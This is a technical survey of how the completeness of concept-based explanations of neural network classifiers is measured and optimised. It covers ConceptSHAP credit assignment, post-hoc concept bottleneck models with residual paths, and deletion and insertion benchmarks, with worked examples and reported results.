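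Statisticians encountered this problem long before concept explanations. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) points out that the full data are trivially sufficient, and that adding directions to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. The usual goal in that field is therefore to find the smallest sufficient subspace, where a subspace is all the linear combinations of a set of directions.

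Some recent work on concept bottleneck models also looks for small concept sets. *ReCBM* (2026) describes a model that can reconstruct some of its concepts from others. The researchers rank the concepts by importance and search the ranking for a compact set that preserves all of the full model's accuracy on both the task and the concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, includes compactness in its measure of completeness. It ranks concepts by how much hiding each one changes the output for the correct class, then adds or removes them in turn. A model scores well if its performance recovers quickly as concepts are added and falls quickly as they are removed. Two models with equally sufficient concepts can therefore score differently if one spreads the evidence more evenly, so CBM-Bench scores aren't interchangeable with η.

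Making a concept set more compact helps only up to a point. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. The network's output meets this definition, because any sufficient set of concept scores determines it. The smallest complete explanation of "zebra" would therefore be the network's own zebra output, which does not explain the prediction.

### Many equally complete sets

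Two different concept sets can be equally complete. Suppose the concept scores are plain inner products, without a threshold, and a photograph scores 3 for "striped" and 4 for "horse-shaped". Now replace these concepts with two mixtures:

- 0.6 × striped + 0.8 × horse-shaped, which gives 5;
- 0.8 × striped − 0.6 × horse-shaped, which gives 0.

A decoder can undo the mixing by computing 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 and 0.8 × 5 − 0.6 × 0 = 4. The mixtures contain the same information as the original scores, so η is the same for both sets. The same is true for any mixing that a decoder can reverse. *Fisher Lecture* (2007) makes the equivalent point about regression, that the subspace is of interest rather than any particular directions within it. But people care a great deal about the directions when they interpret concepts, because few could name a direction like "0.8 times as striped minus 0.6 times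 as horse-shaped".

A threshold breaks this equivalence. If a patch has a cosine of 0.15 with each of two perpendicular concept vectors, a threshold of β = 0.2 sets both to zero. Its cosine with the vector halfway between them is about 0.21, which is above the threshold. The completeness score therefore depends on the exact vectors as well as on their subspace. But the set with the higher score isn't guaranteed to be the more meaningful one, so the threshold doesn't solve the problem.

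Choosing among equally complete sets takes extra assumptions. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) work out when a method is guaranteed to find the true factors behind a set of images, apart from their order and scale. They assume that each factor has a direction in the activations. Principal component analysis then succeeds if the factors are uncorrelated and vary by different amounts, and their directions are at right angles to one another. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, works without right angles but requires the factors to be independent, with at most one following a bell curve.

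Real concepts often break these rules. Leemann and colleagues describe an image classifier that classified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most jack-o'-lanterns in its data appeared against dark backgrounds. A method that mixed up darkness with the lantern's shape could hide this mistake, even if its concepts were complete. The researchers propose methods that separate factors that occur together by the pixels they affect, since a small change in one factor, such as the colour of a bird's wing, often affects different pixels from a change in another. In their experiments, these methods matched the true factors up to 29% better than competing ones. The guarantees still depend on strict conditions about how the images arise and how the network represents them.

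### Complete but unintelligible

A high score for concepts that nobody understands is harder to interpret because equally complete sets can differ so much in meaning. The network may be basing its decisions on concepts that are hard to explain, as Yeh and colleagues suggest, but the concepts might also be mixtures of ordinary ones, as in the zebra example. Random directions can be complete too if there are enough of them. It therefore makes sense to look for a clearer set in the same subspace before concluding that the network uses concepts unfamiliar to people.

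*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) raises a related objection. A sidechannel model makes predictions from concepts but also has a route that bypasses them. Suppose five concepts capture all the task-relevant information, and the sidechannel uses this information to choose a rule for each prediction. The completeness score would be high, since the rule depends only on information that the concepts contain. But a user could not tell why the model chose that rule. The paper instead proposes measuring how much predictions depend on the sidechannel.

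A concept's score may also encode more than its understandable name suggests. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish a score that encodes all the information about its concept from one that encodes only that information. Ordinary concept bottleneck models are trained for the first. In the worst case, a score labelled "striped" could meet that goal while encoding the entire photograph, which would greatly increase completeness but make the label misleading.

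For these reasons, Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of concepts needs to be evaluated separately from their completeness. Whether the network uses the concepts is also a separate question.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A low measured score has at least five possible causes, and only some of them mean that a concept is missing. Each has a check:

| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
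|---|---|---|
| Weak decoder | Train a larger decoder for longer | The score on new data rises |
| Threshold too high | Lower β or remove it | The score rises |
| Poor concept vector | Replace the concept scores with people's labels for the same concepts | The score rises |
| Wrong layer | Fit vectors for the same concepts at other layers | The score is higher at another layer |
| Missing concept | Add concepts | The score rises, while the other checks change little |

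The decoder and the threshold are the easiest to check because neither needs new concept labels. If the decoder's accuracy is low on both training and new examples, it may be too simple, or the scores may lack the information. If accuracy is high only on the training examples, the decoder has probably memorised them, and a larger one could make the problem worse.

Another test, which doesn't use a decoder, is to search for pairs of inputs that have almost the same concept scores but for which the network makes confident, different predictions. If a zebra and a white tiger make such a pair, a better decoder is unlikely to tell them apart. This test works best when each input has few scores, since close pairs are rare when each photograph has hundreds.

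A low score can come mainly from the concepts rather than the decoder. Kůr and colleagues tested five ways of finding concepts in a ResNet-50 image classifier, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. They compared the original head, run on rebuilt activations, with new heads fitted directly to the concepts. The new heads reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the remaining error probably came from the concepts, though a better head might exist. They measured agreement with the network's outputs rather than accuracy, and worked close to the final layer, so the result may not carry over to a decoder in the middle of a network.

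A concept vector can be poor because it was learned from too few examples or from misleading ones. The simplest test of a stripes vector is whether its scores separate new photographs with stripes from those without. If they don't, a nonlinear classifier can be trained on the same activations. If this classifier detects stripes, the layer contains the concept but not along a single direction. If it doesn't, another layer may be a better choice.

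The test with people's labels shows what a perfect yes-or-no detector would achieve. Suppose labels for "striped" and "horse-shaped" recover 95% of the network's above-chance accuracy, but the concept scores recover only 60%. Then the concepts are good enough, but the vectors don't capture them well. If the concept scores recover more than the labels, the result is harder to interpret, because the scores can also capture where the stripes are and how strong they are, which a label for a whole photograph leaves out.

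The choice of layer can affect the score even when every concept vector is accurate. In a network that computes the XOR of three input bits, a set with two of the bits scores 0 at the first layer. Near the output, a single direction may represent the answer itself and score 1. Moving closer to the output can therefore raise the score simply because the network has already done the computation that the concepts were supposed to explain.

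If the other causes don't account for the low score, a concept is probably missing. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues advise users to label more concepts that might be relevant and recalculate the score. The inputs for which the network and the concept route give different outputs are a good place to look for candidates.

A set can also lack a concept because it contains another one twice. When Yeh and colleagues tested earlier methods on their synthetic images of shapes, some found the same shape repeatedly, and others found directions unrelated to the shapes that mattered. A set of five vectors may then represent only three or four useful concepts.

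Discarding each added concept that fails to raise the score is risky. In the three-bit example, someone who started with A would see no improvement from adding B and might drop it, and then adding C would not help either. Testing candidates in groups avoids this problem, but the number of possible groups grows quickly.

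## Finding complete concept sets and dividing the credit

The completeness score can also guide the search for concepts. Yeh and colleagues choose the number of concepts, m, and train all m concept vectors together with the decoder instead of testing candidates in groups. The aim of training is for the head to predict as many labels correctly as possible. They then use ConceptSHAP to divide the completeness score among the concepts. Later papers often call the whole procedure ConceptSHAP.

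### Training the concepts and the decoder together

Training looks for the concept vectors c₁, …, c_m and the decoder g that maximise the following sum, averaged over the training examples:

log h_y(g(v(x))) + λ₁N − λ₂D

Here h_y is the probability that the head gives to the correct label, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the researchers choose. The other two terms are

N = (1 / mK) Σ_k Σ_{t ∈ T_k} φ(x_t) · c_k

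D = (1 / m(m − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ k} c_j · c_k

T_k contains the K training patches nearest to concept k, and φ(x_t) is the activation vector of one patch. Because activation and concept vectors have length 1, N is the average cosine between a concept and its nearest patches, and D is the average cosine between two different concepts.

The first term is the negated cross-entropy loss. It prevents the set from leaving out information that the labels depend on, but it doesn't measure whether a concept means anything to a person.

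N prevents concepts that match no real patch well. Suppose grass patches and stripe patches point in perpendicular directions. A concept vector halfway between them has a cosine of only 0.71 with either kind, so N pulls it towards one or the other. People learn what a concept means by looking at its nearest patches, and a high N also makes these patches resemble one another. If their average cosine with the concept is 0.9, their average cosine with each other must be at least about 0.81.

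On its own, N would favour a set in which every vector points at the most common kind of patch, such as grass. D discourages this repetition, but only weakly when there are many concepts. With 70 concepts there are 2,415 pairs, so replacing a perpendicular pair with an identical one raises D by about 0.0004. Even with λ₂ = 10, the penalty is only 0.004.

In their preprint, Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average class size, which would be about 270 patches for their animal photographs. They set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.1 for the synthetic shapes and the film reviews. They raised both to 10 for the animal photographs, because the deeper network made optimisation harder and they wanted to keep the concepts interpretable. They advise choosing large weights that keep completeness high, usually above 0.95. On the animal photographs, completeness stayed above 0.9 for weights from 2 to 20.

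The best decoder depends on the concept vectors, but Yeh and colleagues train both at once instead of refitting the decoder after every change to the vectors. Training ends at a local optimum, where no small change would improve the result but a very different set of concepts might. Discovering the concepts and running ConceptSHAP took about three hours in total for the animal dataset on a single graphics card, and less than 20 minutes for each of the other datasets.

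The same reviewer doubted part of the theory behind the first term. Yeh and colleagues compare their method to topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of hidden topics. In their version, each patch has a hidden concept, and the concepts determine the label. An exact calculation would average the label's probability over every possible assignment of concepts to patches, but the method computes this probability once, from the average assignment. The reviewer called this approximation extremely poor unless the assignments vary little. The objection weakens the comparison to topic models more than the method itself, because the completeness score doesn't depend on the comparison.

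### Dividing the score with ConceptSHAP

A completeness score belongs to a whole set, so it doesn't show which concepts contribute most. One could add the concepts one at a time and credit each with the rise in η, but the credit would then depend on the order. ConceptSHAP averages over all possible orders. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The credit for concept i is

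s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {c_i}) − η(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other concepts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before concept i. The second bracket is the rise in η when concept i is added to S.

For example, suppose "striped" has a completeness of 0.6 alone, "horse-shaped" has 0.5, and the two together have 0.9. There are two possible orders:

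| Order | Credit for "striped" | Credit for "horse-shaped" |
|---|---|---|
| "Striped" first | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| "Horse-shaped" first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Duplicates split their credit. If the set contains only "striped" and an exact copy of it, η is 0.6 with either or both. Whichever comes first gets 0.6 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.3, half of what "striped" would get alone. If "horse-shaped" is also in the set, the credits are about 0.27 for each copy of "striped" and 0.37 for "horse-shaped". Adding the copy roughly halves the credit for "striped" and slightly lowers the credit for "horse-shaped", which now comes first in only a third of the orders. A low credit can therefore mean that a concept is unimportant or that the set contains a very similar one.

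ConceptSHAP also gives credit to concepts that are useless alone. In the three-bit XOR example, η stays at 0 until the last bit is added, then rises to 1. Each bit comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets credit of 1/3. But if the set contains only two of the bits, both get 0.

Yeh and colleagues justify the formula with four axioms, which only the Shapley value satisfies together:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the completeness score of the whole set.
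- **Symmetry:** two concepts get equal credit if adding either one to any subset of the others gives the same score.
- **Dummy:** a concept that never changes the score gets no credit.
- **Additivity:** if one score is the sum of two others, each concept's credit is the sum of its credits under those two.

Additivity makes it possible to calculate credits for each class. Yeh and colleagues apply the formula to the class scores η_j. A concept's overall credit is the average of its class credits, weighted by class size. A concept can have negative credit for a class, because adding it may reduce the decoder's accuracy on that class in exchange for a larger gain on others.

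Calculating the credits exactly requires η for every subset of concepts, and in principle each subset needs its own trained decoder. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but 53 have about nine quadrillion, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the credits with KernelSHAP, a regression method. The credits measure how much each concept contributes to recoverable accuracy, not the causal effect of changing that concept inside the network.

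### The synthetic shapes

In the 2020 paper, Yeh and colleagues first tested their method on the synthetic images, for which they knew the correct concepts. Each image contains up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions, but only five kinds affect its labels. A five-layer network learned the labels from 48,000 images. A good method should find five concepts, one for each relevant shape.

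Twenty users judged the concepts by looking at each concept's ten nearest patches and picking the shape the patches most clearly shared. Each user judged two methods, with eight users per method. The researchers also calculated an automated alignment score, which measures how accurately the best-matching concept vector detects each relevant shape. A useless vector would score about 0.5, since each shape appears in half of the images.

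| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the most common choice (of 5) | Automated alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness-aware discovery | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| K-means clustering | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE, using square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE, using image segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not calculated |

Users mostly agreed about what the concepts showed, whichever method had found them. The methods differed more in whether their concepts covered all five relevant shapes, and training for completeness should improve this coverage.

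The comparison has two weaknesses. The reported spread measures only how much users differed in judging a method's concepts, not how much the concepts would vary between runs. The task also puts ACE at a disadvantage, because five of the 15 labels involve XOR and ACE selected its concepts by TCAV score, which can miss XOR relationships.

Another reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues worried that XOR would make the right concepts hard to find, because a set that is almost right scores no better than a useless one. The synthetic test only partly addresses this concern. The method found all five shapes, but each shape also affects labels that don't involve XOR, such as one that is "yes" whenever the third shape is present. Training could have found the shapes from these easier labels. A network whose only output was the XOR of several concepts would be a much harder test.

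*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) reuses the synthetic images to compare its own method with ACE, principal component analysis and k-means. It defines "completeness" as how well a concept covers its associated shape, so its results aren't comparable with η.

### Animal photographs

The second dataset, Animals with Attributes, has 50 classes. Yeh and colleagues used Inception-V3, an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 on this task, and trained 70 concept vectors. Some were nearly identical despite the term that pushes concepts apart, so they removed one vector from each pair with a cosine similarity above 0.95, which left 53. Removing these vectors also affects the ConceptSHAP values, because near-copies share credit.

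ACE looks for concepts within one class at a time, whereas this method searches all classes together and can find concepts that several classes share. The patches nearest to one concept show grass, and that concept ranks high for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. This suggests that the network's activations carry information about the background that helps to identify these animals. Another concept shows an oval head with large black eyes, which rabbits, squirrels and weasels share.

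One reviewer expected k-means and principal component analysis to produce similar galleries of concepts. Another asked for a test of interpretability on real photographs, which the published paper includes. Ten users saw four patches from a concept and had to pick a fifth from three options, two of which were random patches from the same class of animal, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Users were right 73.3% of the time for completeness-aware discovery, 60% for k-means and 26.7% for principal component analysis.

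These percentages correspond to 22, 18 and 8 correct answers out of 30. The test is good evidence that people struggle to interpret principal components. But the four-answer difference between the other two methods could easily be due to chance, especially as each method contributed only three concepts.

### Film reviews and a gap in the credits

Yeh and colleagues trained a four-layer network on 37,500 film reviews and found a set of four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. To interpret each concept, they counted the most frequent words in the 500 ten-word stretches of text nearest to it.

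| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 |

The first two concepts are mostly negative and the last two mostly positive. The third is the least clear. No word appears more than 19 times in its 500 stretches, compared with 168 times for "worst" in the first concept, and one of its nearest stretches contains "i hate". The set recovers nearly all of the network's above-chance accuracy but explains little beyond the network's use of positive and negative language.

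Concept 2 gets more credit than concept 1 even though its words are milder. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 may miss. They also tested the concepts by appending some of these stretches of text to other reviews.

The four credits add up to 0.901, but by the efficiency axiom they should add up to the completeness score, 0.97. Rounding could account for at most about 0.007 of the 0.069 gap.

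Poorly trained decoders for the subsets of one, two or three concepts can't explain the gap if the researchers used the exact formula. In any order, the credits add up to the final score minus the starting score, and everything in between cancels out. That leaves several possibilities:

- The empty set may have scored above 0. A score of 0.069 would mean that a decoder without any concepts was right about 53% of the time, if chance is 50%.
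- The full set may have scored lower in the ConceptSHAP calculation than in the main experiment, for example because the decoder had less training.
- The regression may not have forced the credits to add up exactly.
- The credits may divide a slightly different quantity from the reported score.

The paper doesn't give enough detail to choose between these explanations. The missing amount matters for the ranking because it is much larger than concept 2's lead of 0.026 over concept 1.

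### When principal components would be enough

Principal component analysis would be a simpler way to find complete concepts if it worked. An earlier abstract by Yeh and colleagues reports that both of their original definitions of completeness lead to it under certain assumptions. The published paper moves the proof to an appendix.

The proof requires the network's outputs to match the labels perfectly and the head to preserve distances. Together, these conditions are even more restrictive than they look. If the network is always exactly right, all zebra photographs have the same output. A head that preserves distances can produce the same output only from the same activations, so all zebra photographs must have identical activations at the chosen layer. With three classes, the activations of all the photographs would be three points, the corners of an equilateral triangle. The first part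 of the network would already have finished the classification, leaving no concepts such as stripes or manes to find in the activations.

In a more realistic layer, the activations contain plenty of variation that doesn't affect the prediction. Suppose background brightness has a variance of 9, stripes have a variance of 1, the two are independent, and the head responds only to stripes. If we keep only one concept, principal component analysis chooses brightness, which preserves 90% of the variance but gives η = 0. Training for completeness would choose stripes, which preserves only 10% of the variance but gives η = 1.

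### Judging a method by its own objective

Yeh and colleagues report that their method has the highest completeness of those they compared, on both the synthetic shapes and the animals. This is unsurprising, since only their method trains its concepts to be complete. Measuring accuracy on new images shows that the decoder hasn't merely memorised the training set, but it doesn't remove the advantage of training for completeness.

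Their ablation, a test that removes part of the method, has the same limitation. Completeness was much lower without the first term of the objective, so concepts can be distinct and have nearby patches without forming a complete set. But the ablation can't show that the more complete concepts explain the network better.

A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues considered the direct optimisation a strength, arguing that the method is trustworthy because it maximises how well the explanation fits the network. But the reviewer wrote that, from the description alone, they would have doubted that people could interpret the concepts. They also questioned the choice of datasets and thought the authors' reply only partly resolved the concern about generality. The area chair was more positive, judging in the meta-review that the reply had convincingly addressed the initial doubts.

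The first term rewards any vector that helps recover the labels, including one that only detects zebras. The other two terms wouldn't penalize such a vector, because its nearest patches would all show zebras and it would differ from the vectors for other animals. With 53 concepts and 50 classes, the method could learn one such vector per class. The grass concept shows that the method also finds more general properties, but the completeness score would be high even if it didn't.

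Tests that don't use completeness are therefore more informative. Leemann and colleagues compared methods on a bird species classifier by measuring how closely concept scores matched labelled attributes, such as whether a bird is mainly white. With 30 concepts, the average correlation was 0.545 for Yeh and colleagues' method, 0.527 for ACE and 0.440 for principal component analysis. For the single best concept, principal component analysis scored higher than Yeh and colleagues' method, at 0.789 against 0.655. Training for completeness gave better concepts on average than principal component analysis, but only slightly better than ACE, which uses clustering. Leemann and colleagues describe this comparison as an initial one.

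Results on time series, such as sensor readings, are less favourable. In *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025) planted known features in three synthetic datasets and trained three kinds of network on them. In two of the datasets, the completeness-based method never found a concept that matched a planted feature. One of these datasets marked one class with an upward bump and the other with a downward bump. A single concept can be enough for this task, because a network that detects the downward bump can infer the other class from its absence. Once one concept recovers the labels, adding useful information to the remaining concepts does not improve the first term.

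ConceptSHAP also failed to converge to coherent credits in several of their runs. Holzapfel and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy, since removing any one of several redundant concepts leaves accuracy unchanged. Redundancy would make a measure based only on removing single concepts fail, but the full Shapley formula would still give ten interchangeable concepts 0.1 each. Sampling error may be a better explanation. They used 20 iterations of random sampling. If each iteration is one random order, the concept that comes first gets all the credit in that iteration, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07.

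The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older method. Holzapfel and colleagues were testing it against their own method, and to make training converge they set λ₁ to 0.0001, a thousandth of the value Yeh and colleagues used for the synthetic shapes. This nearly removes the term that pulls concepts towards real patches.

Tests with planted features remain common. *CENDRe* (2026) also uses them, and scores separately whether a method finds the features and whether it ranks them as important. These tests assume that the network relies on the planted features, which may be false if it has learned a shortcut.

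*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) reports how often people could spot a text example that didn't belong to a concept. Over seven comparisons, accuracy ranged from 43% to 85% for Yeh and colleagues' completeness-based method and from 70% to 90% for a newer method, which did better in all seven. But the newer method trains the classifier itself to use understandable concepts, while the completeness-based method explains an existing network. Some of the difference may therefore come from the networks rather than how the methods search for concepts.

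## Replacing the head: accuracy as concepts are added

Researchers who calculate a completeness score keep the network's own head, h. In their post-hoc concept bottleneck models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead replace it with a new linear predictor, so each class's output is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. With m concepts and n classes, training minimises

average cross-entropy loss + (λ / mn) × [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw²]

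The sums run over all the weights w, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The |w| part makes many weights exactly zero, so each class uses fewer concepts. For roses, the largest weights belong to "flower", "thorns" and "red".

### What a drop in accuracy means

The new predictor learns from the correct labels, without input from the old head. Its accuracy therefore shows whether the concept scores predict those labels, but it is weaker evidence about how the old network made its predictions.

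The two can differ greatly. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model to label sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusion. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the five classes, was 27.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. They then trained a linear predictor on 7,853 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the same model's activations, and it reached 70.9%. The completeness formula would give these numbers a score of about 6.5. The features predict the correct labels well, but the predictor is a poor guide to the model's own answers, which are usually wrong.

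Keeping the old head prevents this only if the decoder is simple. With a flexible decoder, keeping the head and replacing it differ in practice mainly in how complicated a rule they allow for combining the concepts. In the film reviews that contain "good", "not good", "bad" or "not bad", suppose one concept represents negation and another a positive adjective. A linear predictor can get at most three of the four phrases right, while a two-layer decoder can get all four. A large drop with a linear predictor may therefore mean that the concepts are sufficient but a weighted sum can't express how they combine.

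The size of the drop also depends on the model used for comparison. For the everyday photographs of CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' "original model" was a linear predictor that they trained on the activations of CLIP, a network that maps images and text into a shared space. There was no existing head to replace, so the fall from 70.1% to 52.0% compares two new predictors, one using all the activations and one using 170 concept scores. Accuracy rose to 60.0% when they replaced the 170 concepts with 527 obtained by running short text descriptions through CLIP, so the original concept bank was responsible for a good part of the loss.

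A weak network's accuracy is also easier to match than a strong one's. On the dataset of 200 bird species, the post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues scored 58.8%, against 61.2% for the original network. Ghosh and colleagues applied the same method to two stronger networks, and accuracy fell from 88% to 76% for one and from 92% to 85% for the other. Both of these concept models predicted the species better than the first had, but they fell further below their original networks.

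### A residual path for what the concepts miss

Yuksekgonul and colleagues recover lost accuracy by adding a residual path, a second linear predictor, r, that uses the raw activations. If p is the predictor that uses the concept scores, the output becomes

p(v(x)) + r(Φ(x))

They train p first, freeze it, and only then train r. The order matters because r has access to everything in the activations. If they trained both together, r could learn most of the task and leave the concepts with little to contribute. Training r last also means that anyone can remove it and get the concept-only model back unchanged.

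The accuracy that r adds roughly measures what the concepts miss. The last two columns below give Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results as shares of the original model's above-chance performance, as in the completeness score.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original model | Concepts only | With residual path | Share from concepts | Share added by residual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
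| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Bird species | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.74 | 0.20 |

The skin-lesion rows use AUROC, and the other rows use accuracy. The ISIC gain is uncertain because the result with the residual path has a standard error of 0.056.

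The residual path's share probably overstates how much information the concepts lack, because r can also make up for the limits of p. For example, r can supply a combination of two concepts that p can't compute from their scores.

An experiment on editing models suggests that r can also duplicate information the concepts already capture. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ten datasets in which one class always appears with a particular unrelated concept during training but not in the test. In one of them, every training photograph of a table also contains a dog. They set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the other weights. Averaged over the ten datasets, this kind of edit raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% for the concept-only model, but only from 65.7% to 71.3% for the model with a residual path. They suggest that r still contained information about the unrelated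 concept, even though the bank included that concept.

Counting how often r changes the prediction also helps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that r changes the concept-only prediction when it is wrong and does not change confident predictions. They warn that r may dominate the final output when the concepts are insufficient, and the concept weights would then explain little of that output.

Ghosh and colleagues measure what is left over as a share of inputs rather than as lost accuracy. A selector sends each photograph either to a small interpretable model or to a residual network. They then split the residual network in the same way, and repeat until the interpretable models cover at least 90% of the photographs or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. For one of the bird networks, the interpretable models covered 95% of the photographs with 91% accuracy. The original network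 also did badly on the remaining photographs, so some of them may be hard to classify by any method, and adding concepts might not help with those.

### Accuracy against the number of concepts

A single drop in accuracy describes one concept set of one size. Plotting accuracy against the number of concepts shows whether a smaller set would have done nearly as well.

Ghosh and colleagues published curves of this kind in 2023, using the completeness score η. They ranked concepts by the attention weights that their interpretable models had learned, then calculated η for the top few. The scores of 0.9 and 0.75 described earlier are for ten concepts. They also ran the test in reverse by setting the top ten concepts to zero, which reduced accuracy by 53% for their method, 42% for a post-hoc bottleneck model and 28% for a bottleneck model trained with concept labels.

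More recent work uses much larger pools of concepts. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, its output activations. Language models then name the features and discard names that are not visible in a photograph or not useful for the task. An algorithm repeatedly adds the concept that most improves the reconstruction of the image embeddings from the concepts' text embeddings. Finally, the method writes each photograph's embedding as a weighted sum of concept vectors, discards the remainder, and trains a linear predictor on the sum.

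This model averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear predictor that used CLIP's activations directly. Two earlier concept-based methods, LaBo and Res-CBM, averaged 85.72% and 83.39%. With a smaller version of CLIP and three datasets, the averages were 76.88% for the new method, 77.01% without concepts and 68.04% for a post-hoc concept bottleneck model.

Gong and colleagues also varied the number of concepts on the same three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the bird species). Accuracy was already reasonable with 50 concepts and nearly stopped rising at about 300. Their selection method beat random choice from the same pool most clearly when there were few concepts, so the choice of concepts matters less when the set is large enough.

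This is partly due to geometry. The larger CLIP model's embeddings have 768 numbers, and the algorithm accepts only concepts whose vectors are linearly independent. A weighted sum of 768 such vectors can reproduce any embedding exactly, whatever the concepts are called. Gong and colleagues searched for the best number of concepts per photograph between 650 and the whole pool. An explanation with 650 terms isn't sparse enough to help a reader, so the same explanation shouldn't be credited with both the full model's near-perfect accuracy and the readability of a 50-concept model.

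Stammer and colleagues choose concepts to match a network's outputs rather than its activations. They start with a frozen network, a two-layer head that they train on its activations, and a pool of thousands of features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, they predict the head's outputs from the concepts chosen so far and find the inputs with the largest errors. In those images, they look for patches that influence the head but not the concept-based predictor. From the features active in those patches, they add the one whose scores best match the remaining errors. In one round on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, this added a toothed-chain concept that improved chainsaw recognition.

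The final predictor trains on the correct labels with nested dropout. Each training step keeps the first concepts discovered, up to a random number, and sets the rest to zero. This lets the same predictor work with the first five concepts, the first 50 or all of them.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Balanced accuracy minus the head's (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
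| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |
| News topics | 4 | 94 | −0.2 |
| Sentences from medical abstracts | 5 | 100 | 0.0 |

The language model in the last row has a trained head and is different from the one in the earlier example. The table compares accuracies, so it doesn't show how often the concept-based predictor and the head agree.

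Most of the accuracy comes from the first few concepts. On Imagenette, the dog breeds, and the mix of animals and machines, 27 or fewer were enough for 90% of the predictor's final accuracy. The skin lesions needed 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice that to reach 98%, which Stammer and colleagues attribute to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak head. Selecting concepts at random raised the average number of concepts across the six image datasets from 145 to 231 and widened the accuracy gap from 0.4 points to 2.1.

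Most of these sets are much smaller than Gong and colleagues' 300 concepts. The networks, datasets and pools differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the selection rules probably explain some of the difference. Concepts chosen for reconstruction, like principal components, can capture details that don't affect the class. This might also be why Gong and colleagues found that the number of concepts they needed didn't depend on the number of classes.

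### Removing and restoring concepts

*CBM-Bench* turns curves like these into a standard measure, which it calls output completeness. It first calculates how useful each concept is:

u(k) = average of |s(x) − s₋ₖ(x)|

Here s(x) is the model's output for the correct class before conversion to probabilities, and s₋ₖ(x) is the same output after concept k is set to zero. The benchmark ranks the concepts separately for each class. It then removes concepts in this order (deletion) or restores them in the same order (insertion), and summarises the results by the area under each curve. A good model has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

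The table gives results for three kinds of bottleneck model, all trained with concept labels. The standard model passes on a graded score for each concept, the embedding model passes on 16 numbers per concept, and the yes-or-no model passes on only whether each concept is present.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy with all concepts | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | Standard | 70% | 0.097 | 0.742 |
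| Bird species | Embedding | 73% | 0.465 | 0.708 |
| Bird species | Yes-or-no | 72% | 0.088 | 0.719 |
| PartImageNet | Standard | 71% | 0.062 | 0.652 |
| PartImageNet | Embedding | 75% | 0.502 | 0.668 |
| PartImageNet | Yes-or-no | 9% | 0.010 | 0.095 |

The embedding model has by far the largest deletion areas, which suggests that it spreads the evidence over many concepts.

PartImageNet has 158 classes but 40 concepts, such as "quadruped head" and "car side mirror". A predictor given perfect yes-or-no labels for all 40 reaches only about 12% accuracy, so the concepts are not enough to tell the classes apart. The standard model's 71% accuracy must therefore come largely from leakage, which is information in the graded scores beyond whether each part is present.

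The yes-or-no model has the best deletion area on PartImageNet only because its accuracy never exceeded about 9%. A model that guessed at random would also score well, so a deletion area means little without the accuracy of the full model.

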